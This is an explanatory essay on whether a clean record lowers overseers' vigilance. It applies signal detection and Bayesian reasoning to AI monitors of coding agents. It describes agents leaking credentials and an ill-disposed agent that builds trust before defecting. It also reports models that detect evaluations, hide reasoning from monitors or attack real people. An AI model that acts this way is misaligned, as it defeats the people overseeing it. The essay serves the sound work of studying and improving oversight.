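# How a history of good behavior affects evaluators' vigilance toward a later violation

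## What does it mean to say that a good record lowers vigilance?

Vigilance is an overseer's readiness to catch what goes wrong. An overseer is any person or AI system that checks another's conduct, such as an auditor going through a company's accounts, a factory inspector, an engineer who approves a coding assistant's commands, or a language model that screens another model's actions. Psychologists use "vigilance" for sustained attention to rare events, and they call its decline over a long watch the vigilance decrement. A related question is whether an overseer becomes less likely to catch or condemn a harmful act after a long run of harmless ones.

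An actor's record is what the overseer knows about the actor's earlier conduct. A clean record contains no known violation, and a violation is any act that the overseer should flag, whether deliberate or accidental. A clean record stays clean if the overseer misses a violation, so poor checking can create a record that later seems to justify checking less.

### A coding agent and its 401st step

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. Each request it makes to use a tool, such as to read a file or run a command, is a tool call, and the agent uses the result to decide what to do next. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a payment service keeps failing its tests. The agent's first 400 tool calls are harmless. It searches the code, reads logs, edits a few functions and reruns the tests. With call 401 it sends the company's database credentials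 to an outside address. The tests now pass, and the agent reports that the job is done.

The case is invented, but similar incidents have been reported. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with the AI company's own coding agent, including one in which it uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

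Such an act can have several causes. Anthropic attributes its own incidents to overeagerness, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. An agent can also misjudge how much a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file, or pursue a goal of its own. In every case, the overseer's task is to flag call 401.

An episode is the whole run, from the engineer's request to the final report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" instead. The transcript is the written log of the episode, including the messages, the tool calls and their results. Two kinds of AI overseer may read all or part of it. A monitor is a language model or other classifier that reads the agent's actions and flags dangerous ones, preferably before they take effect. A judge is a language model that scores a piece of work or a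 whole episode, or decides whether it passes, usually against a written list of criteria.

Companies use these overseers in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response.

### Looking, noticing and judging

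The engineer's company discovers the leak a week later and wants to know why nobody stopped it. The oversight could have failed at three points, and a clean record might have contributed to a failure at any of them.

The overseer may never have looked at call 401. Perhaps the engineer read the first fifty calls carefully, found nothing wrong and approved the rest unread. A judge may also never examine the leaked credentials because its designers set it up to grade only whether the tests pass.

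A monitor can skip some calls under a fixed rule, whatever the agent's record. Anthropic exempts file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder from the monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of the 400 harmless calls in the example would be exempt. The monitor would still check call 401, however well the agent had behaved until then, because that call sends data over the network. An engineer who had stopped reading because of the agent's good record would miss it.

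Or the overseer looked at the command but did not notice the outside address, because the command resembled the thirty network requests before it.

The last possibility is that the overseer notices the act but judges it too leniently. The engineer sees the credentials going out and assumes the agent must have had a reason, because it has been careful all morning. AI monitors make similar errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, sometimes because the user had earlier approved a similar action.

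Lenient judging can also weaken the response to a violation that the overseer still flags. The engineer might report the leak as a minor slip and keep the agent running, but would have shut down an unfamiliar agent for the same act. This case would count as a success in any tally of flagged violations. To detect the effect, researchers have to ask overseers how serious the act was or what penalty they would impose.

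An overseer flags a violation only if it gets through all three stages, so the probabilities multiply:

P(flag) = P(look) × P(notice, having looked) × P(judge it a violation, having noticed)

A drop in any one factor produces the same drop in the total, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell which factor fell.

### Catch rate, false alarms, sensitivity and threshold

Measuring vigilance requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of real violations that an overseer flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless acts that the overseer flags. The first is not enough by itself, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

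Signal detection theory uses these two rates to separate an overseer's threshold from their sensitivity. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Every act arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Violations arouse more on average than harmless acts, but the two groups overlap. For example, a harmless upload to the company's outside bug tracker looks alarming, while a leak to an address with a familiar-looking name may arouse little suspicion. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the overseer flags an act. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie, and so how well the overseer can tell violations from harmless acts wherever the threshold is set.

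The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84, z(0.10) = −1.28 and z(0.02) = −2.05. An overseer who cannot tell violations from harmless acts at all has a d′ of zero.

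Take a reviewer who at first catches 80% of violations and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless acts:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

Some months later, after a long run of good behavior, the catch rate has dropped to 50%. If false alarms have dropped to 2%, then

d′ = 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05

The reviewer can tell good from bad almost exactly as well as before and simply demands more evidence before speaking up. If false alarms are still at 10%, the result is different:

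d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28

Now the reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart.

Skipping acts is harder to classify. Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold are unchanged, but the reviewer leaves three in eight acts unread. The catch and false-alarm rates fall in the same proportion, to 50% and 6.25%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 1.5, which looks like a partial loss of sensitivity even though the reviewer is just as good at detecting violations in the acts that are read. Any study of noticing therefore has to record separately which acts the reviewer read.

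| What changed in the reviewer | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Demands more evidence | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Tells acts apart less well | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Skips three acts in eight | 50% | 6.25% | 1.5 overall, 2.1 on acts read | 1.3 on acts read |

The right remedy depends on why the catch rate fell. A manager who finds it at 50% might tell the reviewer to flag more. If the reviewer had only started requiring more evidence before flagging, the catch rate can return to 80% with about 11% false alarms, close to the original levels. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity would have to flag 33% of harmless acts to get back to 80%, or about 130 of the agent's 400 harmless calls. If the reviewer is skipping calls, no instruction about flagging can raise the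 catch rate above 62.5%, because the reviewer can't flag calls they haven't read. Stanislaw and Todorov make the same point about factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of threshold, and remedies based on that diagnosis would fail if the cause were a loss of sensitivity.

A monitor's catch rate can fall even as it gets better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Claude Code's monitor works in two steps: a quick filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic reports that the filter alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. With the slower check added, misses rise to 17% and false alarms fall to 0.4%. Putting these rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the full system. These estimates are rough, since the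 misses come from only 52 dangerous actions and the false alarms from a separate set of 10,000 ordinary ones, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows bell curves with the same spread for both kinds of act. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly doubtful. Researchers can test it with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

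Many papers also report the threshold as c, which is measured from the midpoint between the two groups of acts instead of from the average harmless act. On that scale, c is 0.22 for the original reviewer, 1.03 for the stricter one and 0.64 for the one who lost sensitivity. c rose for the reviewer who lost sensitivity, even though this reviewer flags harmless acts as often as before, because the two groups drew closer together and the midpoint moved. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of a stricter overseer unless false alarms also fell.

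A more common obstacle is that false alarms are too rare to measure reliably. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that when an overseer hardly ever raises one, a stricter threshold can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity, because the false-alarm rate has no room left to fall. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of violations with a 1% false-alarm rate, then drops to catching 50%. The false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.08% if only the threshold moved, but stay at 1% if only sensitivity fell. In a test with 100 harmless acts, however, a reviewer whose true rate is 1% will raise no false alarms about 37% of the time. Good monitors operate in this range, so telling the two explanations apart takes thousands of harmless acts.

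### Length, rarity and fatigue

Even a perfectly measured decline might not be caused by the good record. By call 401, the agent has behaved well for a long time, but the transcript is also long, violations have been very rare, and a human reviewer has been reading for hours. Any of these could make the reviewer miss the leak, and each needs a different remedy.

A long transcript makes a dangerous line hard to find whether or not the overseer trusts the agent. One such line among hundreds would be just as hard to find if the others were full of known violations. The remedy is to give the overseer less to read at a time, by splitting the transcript or leaving parts out. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls before its monitor reads the transcript. Its engineers think this helps partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read, and partly because the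 agent has less room to present its actions favorably.

Prevalence is the share of all the acts an overseer checks that are violations. In the example, it is one in 401, or about 0.25%. An overseer who almost never meets a violation may come to expect none and demand more evidence before flagging one. This can happen even if every act comes from a different stranger, so that no actor has a record. Skinner and Giesbrecht list prevalence, instructions and rewards among the things researchers have used to shift thresholds. A company can raise prevalence by planting test violations among the acts to be checked, or it can increase the penalty reviewers face for a miss. Shortening the transcript would not change the overseer's expectation.

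Fatigue is a state of the overseer, so a tired reviewer misses things in the work of trusted and distrusted agents alike. Breaks, shorter shifts or handing over to a colleague help the reviewer recover. Planting test violations would show how bad the problem was but wouldn't reduce the fatigue. A language model that begins each check afresh hardly tires in this sense, though long material and rare violations might still affect its vigilance.

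Everyday terms tend not to distinguish these causes. Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" for what happens when users have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. This is an effect of the agent's record only if the user has come to trust that particular agent. The user may instead be worn out, or may have learned that refusals are almost never needed.

A good record should make a reviewer more lenient only toward the agent that earned it, whereas tiredness and low expectations carry over when the reviewer turns to an unknown agent. The direct remedy for this leniency is to hide the record, for instance by having a second reviewer check call 401 without knowing which agent made it, or by using a stateless monitor, which sees only the current action. A stateless monitor also has far less to read, so if it catches more, the cause may be either the missing record or the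 shorter input. Separating the two takes an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Hiding the record also has a drawback, because a clean record is evidence about the actor and an overseer may sometimes be right to check less because of it.

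## When is it reasonable to check less after a good record?

Checking takes time and money, and an overseer who checks every actor equally hard spends most of that effort on harmless acts. A clean record can help the overseer decide which actors to check less. How much less depends on why an actor might go wrong. The record is good evidence of future behavior if the actor just makes occasional mistakes, but much weaker evidence if it behaves well in order to be trusted.

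### What 500 clean steps establish

Suppose an overseer checked all 500 steps an agent took and found no violations. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance p of being a violation, whatever happened before it, so the chance of 500 clean steps is (1 − p)^500. That chance is 0.7% if p is 1%, and 5% if p is 0.6%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff and call 0.6% the 95% upper bound on p, because any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

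By a shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an agent's violation rate after n clean steps is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. The exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 6% after 50 clean steps, 0.597% after 500, and 0.06% after 5,000. Even the 0.6% bound isn't very comforting, because an agent with that rate would commit about three violations in its next 500 steps.

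Bayesian updating gives a best estimate instead of an upper bound. The overseer starts with a belief about the agent's violation rate (a prior) and revises it according to how well each possible rate predicts the record. If every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, the chance that the next step is a violation is 1/(n + 2) after n clean steps, or about 0.2% after 500. That prior is harsh, since it puts the chance of a violation on the first step at one half. If a second overseer had seen similar agents commit one violation in 100 steps, and counted each of those steps the same as one of the agent's own, the estimate would start at 1% and fall to 1 in 600, or 0.17%, after the same 500 clean steps. The two overseers nearly agree after a long record, and the second has good reason to be roughly one-sixth as worried as before.

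These calculations count only the steps that somebody checked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the safety of treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was whenever a trial reports none. If an overseer catches only half of all violations, 500 apparently clean steps put the bound at 1.2%. The engineer who read the first fifty of the coding agent's 400 calls and approved the rest unread has a record of only fifty steps, so the bound is 6%, not the 0.75% that 400 properly checked calls would give.

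### Rarer violations justify a higher threshold

An overseer who expects fewer violations should also demand more evidence before flagging one. The amount of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the act is a violation than if it is harmless. Let p be the prevalence, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

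P(violation, given the evidence) × C_M > P(harmless, given the evidence) × C_FA

Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold on the evidence itself. The overseer should flag the act when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_M

At a prevalence of 1%, the first factor on the right is 99. At 0.1%, it is 999, so the overseer should demand about ten times as much evidence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this drop in prevalence raises the required ratio from about 1 to about 10.

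The effect on the catch rate can be large. If violations become ten times rarer for the reviewer whose d′ was 2.12, and the same bell curves apply, the best threshold moves from 1.1 to 2.1 standard deviations above the average harmless act. The catch rate then falls from 86% to 49%, and false alarms fall from 15% to 1.6%. This is close to what happened to the reviewer who simply began to demand more evidence, so that reviewer may have adjusted correctly if violations had become that much rarer.

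Over 10,000 acts, the reviewer now misses about 5 violations instead of 14, because there are far fewer violations to miss. Going back to the old threshold would catch nearly 4 of those 5 but add about 1,300 false alarms, or roughly 350 for each extra violation caught. Avoiding a miss justifies only 100 false alarms. So a falling catch rate doesn't prove that an overseer has become careless. Whether the lower rate is a mistake depends on how common violations are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

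A good record can also make a missed violation more harmful, because people tend to give a trusted agent wider permissions. If violations become a tenth as common but each miss does ten times the harm, the best threshold hardly changes.

Similar arithmetic applies to whether the overseer should look at an act at all. Leaving false alarms aside, reading an act is worthwhile when prevalence × catch rate × C_M exceeds the cost of reading it. Suppose reading a call takes 50 cents of an engineer's time, a leak costs $10,000, and the engineer would catch 80% of leaks. Reading is then worthwhile if more than one call in 16,000 is a leak. The agent would need 48,000 clean calls for the rule of three to put the leak rate below that level. When a miss costs this much, a few hundred clean calls are far too few to justify ending checks.

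### An agent that waits

So far we have assumed that the agent has a fixed violation rate, like the failure rate of a light bulb. That assumption is wrong if the agent chooses when to misbehave.

Suppose there are two types of agent. A well-disposed agent never commits a violation, and an ill-disposed one sometimes does. Before seeing any conduct, the overseer puts the probability that the agent is ill-disposed at 1%. After a clean record,

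P(ill-disposed, given the record) = 0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 0.99)

where L is the chance that an ill-disposed agent would produce that record. If it slips on 1% of steps, L is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The probability that the agent is ill-disposed falls to about 0.007%, and the overseer has excellent grounds to relax. If it behaves perfectly until a valuable opportunity comes along, L is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. The 500 steps have told the overseer nothing about the agent's type.

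| How an ill-disposed agent behaves | Chance of 500 clean steps | Probability that the agent is ill-disposed, after 500 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Slips on 1% of steps | 0.66% | 0.007% |
| Slips on 0.1% of steps | 61% | 0.61% |
| Slips on 0.01% of steps | 95% | 0.95% |
| Never slips before a valuable opportunity | 100% | 1% |

An overseer rarely knows how an ill-disposed agent would behave. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being ill-disposed, and that half of ill-disposed agents are careless, slipping on 1% of steps, while the other half are patient and don't slip during the record. After 500 clean steps, the probability that the agent is ill-disposed falls to about 0.5%, because nearly all the careless ones would have slipped by then. After 5,000 clean steps it is still about 0.5%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the early part of a record, and beyond a certain length more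 good behavior adds almost nothing.

A spotless record can even count slightly against an agent. If well-disposed agents make honest mistakes on 0.1% of steps, and a patient ill-disposed agent is careful enough to avoid them, then 500 clean steps raise the probability of ill will from 1% to about 1.6%. If both types make honest mistakes equally often, the record again leaves the probability unchanged.

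Confusing the careless agent with the patient one matters most when the opportunity arrives. If an ill-disposed agent would certainly take it, the prevalence for that one act is 1%, the same as with no record. An overseer who used 0.007% instead would demand about 150 times too much evidence before flagging the act. But the patient agent does no harm on the ordinary steps before the opportunity, so checking them lightly adds little risk. An overseer can therefore check routine work less while fully scrutinizing the few acts where an agent could do serious damage.

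The 1% prior is invented, and the conclusion depends on how much of that 1% consists of patient agents, which behave well while waiting for a chance to misbehave. The incidents that Anthropic attributed to overeagerness involved no such waiting. But a clean record can't rule out a patient agent, because a well-disposed agent would produce the same record.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

An actor with bad intentions may have good reason to behave well for a long time. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyzed the general problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An informant repeatedly advises a decision-maker, and may be a friend who wants the decisions to turn out well or an enemy who wants them to turn out badly. A friend gives accurate advice. An enemy does the same at first, because lying at once would expose it for a small gain, and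 then lies about a decision that matters once it has become credible.

In a made-up example, an enemy would gain 1 unit by lying today and 50 by lying about a decision due next year. Even with a 20% chance of losing its position before then, waiting has an expected value of 40, so it waits. If today's decision were the biggest one it ever expected to influence, it would lie today. The enemy protects its reputation until a lie would gain enough to justify losing it. The decision-maker is therefore most exposed on the largest decisions, which are also the ones where relying on a long record is most tempting.

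In Sobel's theory, an enemy provides real services while it builds a reputation, and the decision-maker benefits from them. Sobel uses the theory to explain why people can sensibly keep up long relationships without binding contracts. Trusting someone of doubtful motives on small matters can be worthwhile, as long as the arrangement limits the damage a single betrayal can do.

In the model, informants can demonstrate reliability only through their actions, the decision-maker finds out afterwards whether the advice was good, and the informant plans ahead and can tell which decisions matter. AI agents fit these assumptions imperfectly. Their overseers have other evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning and the probes that OpenAI runs on its models' internal activity. But a credential leak may never be discovered, in which case the agent keeps its reputation and can betray its overseer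 again. And an agent that starts each episode with no memory of the last has no long-term reputation to plan around. It could still have acquired, in training, a tendency to behave well except when an opportunity looks valuable enough, which would produce the same record as planning around a reputation.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool that many Linux systems include. In February 2024 a contributor with a clean record of more than two years added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's machines. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how the contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, got into a position to add it.

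Tan sent a small first patch in October 2021 and more after that. The early ones still look innocent to Cox. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid, and his time and health limited how much he could do. In the spring of 2022, other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, began to complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Tan was merging changes directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Tan changed the settings of Google's automated testing service so that its bug reports would go to Tan. Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch.

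Tan's good record led to a role as co-maintainer. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, so Tan could avoid formal review without it becoming more lenient.

Andres Freund, a software developer from outside the project, discovered the backdoor while running small speed tests, for which he wanted an otherwise quiet machine. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he recalled noticing that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time. He had also seen odd errors from a memory-checking tool in the preceding weeks. He published his warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), on March 29, five weeks after the backdoor went in. By then the affected versions had reached few Linux systems other than pre-release ones. Freund was following up a technical symptom,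 so Tan's reputation had no bearing on whether he noticed it. He at first suspected the copy packaged by Debian, a Linux distribution.

Tan's conduct closely matches the patient agent's. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a software engineering analysis of the attack, concludes that such a pattern remains hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic genuine contributor. In the two-type example, this means L was close to 1, so two years of useful patches were poor evidence about Tan's motives.

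The case is weaker evidence about vigilance. Collin was overstretched and under pressure to hand over the project, and Tan placed the backdoor among test files that few people would have read closely. Collin might also have missed a backdoor in a stranger's patch. One case, chosen because it ended in an attack, also can't show how often this happens. That would require counting the long-serving contributors who gained similar authority, including those who never abused it and any whose abuse nobody has found.

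### Good conduct under suspected testing

Much of an AI model's record comes from tests that developers run before release. If an ill-disposed model can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in tests and misbehave once testing ends.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The article also describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they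 learned that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure when models do act on it by looking for signs in their internal activity that they treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

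How much a clean record shows depends heavily on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose the two-type example has 500 clean test runs instead of 500 steps, and an ill-disposed model slips in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it suspects is a test. If it never suspects a test, the clean runs lower the probability of ill will from 1% to 0.007%. If it suspects 43% of the runs, the probability falls to about 0.06%. If it suspects 96%, the probability falls only to 0.8%, because only about 20 of the 500 runs provide any evidence. These figures illustrate how fast the evidence weakens and are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, which may well behave the same way whatever it suspects.

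When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behavior loses less of its value as evidence than its good behavior does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An overseer should therefore give less weight to a clean test record if the model suspected a test, but should be slow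 to excuse a violation on the same grounds.

### Accidents and changed conditions

If an agent sometimes misreads an instruction or misjudges what a command will delete, those errors should turn up in ordinary work at a roughly steady rate, whether or not the agent has a valuable opportunity to misbehave. The rule of three therefore applies reasonably well. Many copies of the same model can also contribute to one record. A company that has properly checked a million steps across thousands of episodes can put a very low upper bound on the rate of common kinds of mistake.

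The bound holds only while conditions stay the same, and an overall count of clean steps can hide a change. Suppose 30 of the coding agent's 400 harmless calls were network requests and the rest were searches, edits and test runs. The bound is 0.75% for all calls together but about 10% for network requests, the kind of call that leaked the credentials. If the agent had never before sent anything to an outside address, the record would set no bound on how often it does so wrongly.

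Steps within one episode also tend to go right or wrong together. An agent that understands its task will probably get most steps right, and one that misunderstands it may repeat the same error many times. So 500 clean steps on one task are weaker evidence than 500 drawn from many tasks.

An agent's good record can become a poor guide to its later behavior if the agent gets new tools, wider permissions or a new version of the model, or if an attacker hides instructions in a file it reads. If none of the files in its first 400 calls contained such instructions, those calls didn't test how it would respond to them, even if it handled every call faultlessly and is well-disposed.

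## Do people excuse a bad act more readily after good ones?

If the engineer notices that the agent sent the database credentials to an outside address in call 401, they still have to decide whether this was a violation and how serious it was. The 400 harmless calls before it might affect both decisions. Psychologists have studied judgments like these mostly with short stories about people. In some experiments, participants judged a wrongdoer with a good record less harshly, especially when the act could have had an innocent explanation. In others, the good record made no difference or even led participants to judge the wrongdoer more harshly.

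### The halo effect and anchoring

The halo effect is the tendency of a good overall impression to raise the ratings of separate qualities or acts. Thorndike (1920) described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying the scores that army officers gave their men. The officers were supposed to judge each quality separately, but the scores rose and fell together. For one set of three raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Thorndike thought these figures were too high and too even to reflect the men themselves. But fit soldiers may make better leaders, so correlations alone can't show how much of the pattern was error.

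Nisbett and Wilson (1977) avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* by keeping the person the same. They showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher who had a foreign accent and came across as warm in one interview and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview liked his appearance and mannerisms, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had influenced these ratings. A reviewer might likewise sincerely deny that an agent's good record had affected a verdict.

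Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value or verdict on a later judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

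Anchoring, unlike a halo effect, doesn't require an impression of a particular actor, so a reviewer who has just rated a hundred acts as harmless might rate the next one too mildly even if each came from a different stranger. Hiding the actor's name would remove the halo effect but not the anchoring. Neither the interview experiment nor the wheel experiment involved wrongdoing, so they make leniency toward a bad act plausible but don't demonstrate it.

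### When good deeds excuse a transgression

Psychologists use "moral licensing" for two effects. People may allow themselves a questionable act because they have behaved well, or observers may excuse someone else's act because that person has behaved well. *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) reports a pilot and two further studies of the second effect.

In the pilot, participants were more forgiving of transgressors who had earlier done good deeds. Study 1 used blatant transgressions and varied whether the good deeds were in the same domain as the transgression. Participants were somewhat more lenient about sexual harassment when the harasser had fought drug use among teenagers, but not when he had fought sexual harassment, because he then looked like a hypocrite.

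Study 2 repeated these results and added ambiguous transgressions. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, describe one of the stories, in which a corporate executive promotes five White employees and passes over two Black ones. In the blatant version he suggests that African Americans make poor managers. In the ambiguous version he says that he went by competence. Some participants also learned of earlier good deeds, such as fighting to recruit more minority staff. Good deeds now softened the verdict in three of the four combinations:

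| The transgression | Good deeds in the same domain | Good deeds in another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | No leniency, because the actor looked hypocritical | Less condemnation, though participants still saw a violation |
| Ambiguous | Less condemnation, because the act looked less like a violation | Less condemnation, without a change in how participants read the act |

When the executive's violation was blatant and in the same domain as his earlier good deeds, his hypocrisy canceled the leniency, but participants did not condemn him more than a man with no known record.

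Researchers disagree about what people count as hypocrisy. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* contrasts the theory that hypocrites send false signals about their morality with the theory that they enjoy moral benefits they haven't earned, such as feeling more virtuous than their conduct merits. A coding agent that leaked passwords after repeatedly assuring the engineer how carefully it protected them would fit the first theory, but people might not penalize an agent for hypocrisy if it had simply done its work without giving such assurances.

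Observers may also judge differently if they belong to the group at risk. Merritt and colleagues recount an experiment by Czopp (2009) in which a White speaker made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans, sometimes after insisting that he wasn't racist. When he included the disclaimer, White participants found him marginally less racist, while Black participants found him significantly more racist. The Black participants were reacting to a claim of virtue, though, rather than a good deed. By contrast, *Will You Forgive Your Supervisor's Wrongdoings?* (Wang and Chan, 2019) found that employees condemned a supervisor's abuse less if the supervisor had earlier behaved ethically, even when the employees were the victims themselves. They also tended to blame the victims and the organization instead of the supervisor.

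Nisan and Horenczyk (1990) asked Israeli seventh graders about children who were thinking of doing something wrong, such as shoplifting. The seventh graders were more willing to permit it for well-behaved children than for badly behaved ones, but not significantly more willing than for children with a mixed record. Researchers could easily mistake the first difference for a reward for good behavior when it may be a penalty for bad behavior. To isolate the effect of a good record, an experiment needs to compare someone who has one with someone whose past is neutral or unknown.

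### Moral credits and moral credentials

Merritt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which good deeds might soften an observer's judgment of a later bad act. Good deeds may give the actor moral credits, so that the observer still regards the act as wrong but thinks the actor has earned some forgiveness. They may also serve as moral credentials, which change how the observer interprets the act, so that it may no longer look wrong.

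An engineer who treated the agent's good record as credentials would assume that the outside address belonged to some company service and wouldn't flag call 401. An engineer who treated the record as credits would recognize the leak and flag it, but would judge the agent leniently because it had done well all morning.

The two accounts also differ in how long a license lasts. Each bad act uses up credits, so observers should eventually stop excusing repeated wrongdoing. But credentials can excuse any number of acts, as long as the person's record supports an innocent reading of each one. Credentials are therefore more dangerous for oversight, because a series of small violations might never use them up.

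Effron and Monin's results suggest that both processes occur. When the act was ambiguous and in the same domain as the good deeds, participants' interpretation of the act statistically accounted for all of the leniency. When the domains differed, it did not, which fits the credits explanation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the record itself, because it relies on correlations among participants' answers. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to interpret the act as innocent.

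Leniency through credentials can be reasonable. Suppose an upload to an unfamiliar address is 20 times as likely if the agent is leaking data as if it is doing legitimate work. A reviewer who starts with a 10% probability of a leak should then raise it to 69%. If a properly checked record had lowered the starting probability to 1%, the reviewer should raise it only to 17%. Suppose instead that the command sends the password file to a server known to belong to criminals, and is 10,000 times as likely if the agent is leaking data. The reviewer should then reach 99.9% without the record and 99.0% with it. A good record should therefore affect the reviewer's judgment of an ambiguous act far more than of a blatant one, provided that the agent isn't behaving well to gain trust for a later violation.

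This justification doesn't apply to moral credits, because good deeds in another domain can't make a blatant leak harmless, although one might argue that they should reduce the penalty.

### How large is the effect?

The largest effects come from experiments with students at Peking University. In *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* (2022), Ran, Hou and colleagues told 355 of them about Li, who had hacked into other players' accounts in an online game, altered their data and given stolen accounts to friends. About half first read that Li had organized online appeals that raised nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims. All the students then rated Li and the hacking on nine items, which the researchers averaged into a condemnation score from 1 to 7.

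The average was 4.75 among students who knew about Li's appeals and 5.85 among those who didn't. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, was 1.41 (this is a different measure from the d′ of signal detection). If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, there is about an 84% chance that a randomly chosen student who didn't know about the appeals would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen student who did.

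In a second experiment with 170 students, the gap was nearly the same (d = 1.27). Another group read that Li had once paid people to praise an online shop. Their average of 5.97 was not significantly higher than the 5.71 of students who knew nothing of Li's past. So the good deed seemed to help Li more than the bad one hurt, although scores had less room to rise than to fall.

In a third experiment, Ran and colleagues told some of the 220 participants that the victim was a student at their own university. These participants condemned Li more than the others did, but participants in both groups judged Li less harshly if they knew about the charity appeals. Based on the reported averages, the overall effect of knowing about the appeals was a d of about 0.9.

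In all three experiments, the average immorality rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, even among students who knew about the charity work. Ran and colleagues take this as support for moral credits over credentials, since the students still saw the hacking as immoral. The test is weak because credentials could also make an act look somewhat less wrong without making it look innocent. Account theft is also hard to interpret as innocent.

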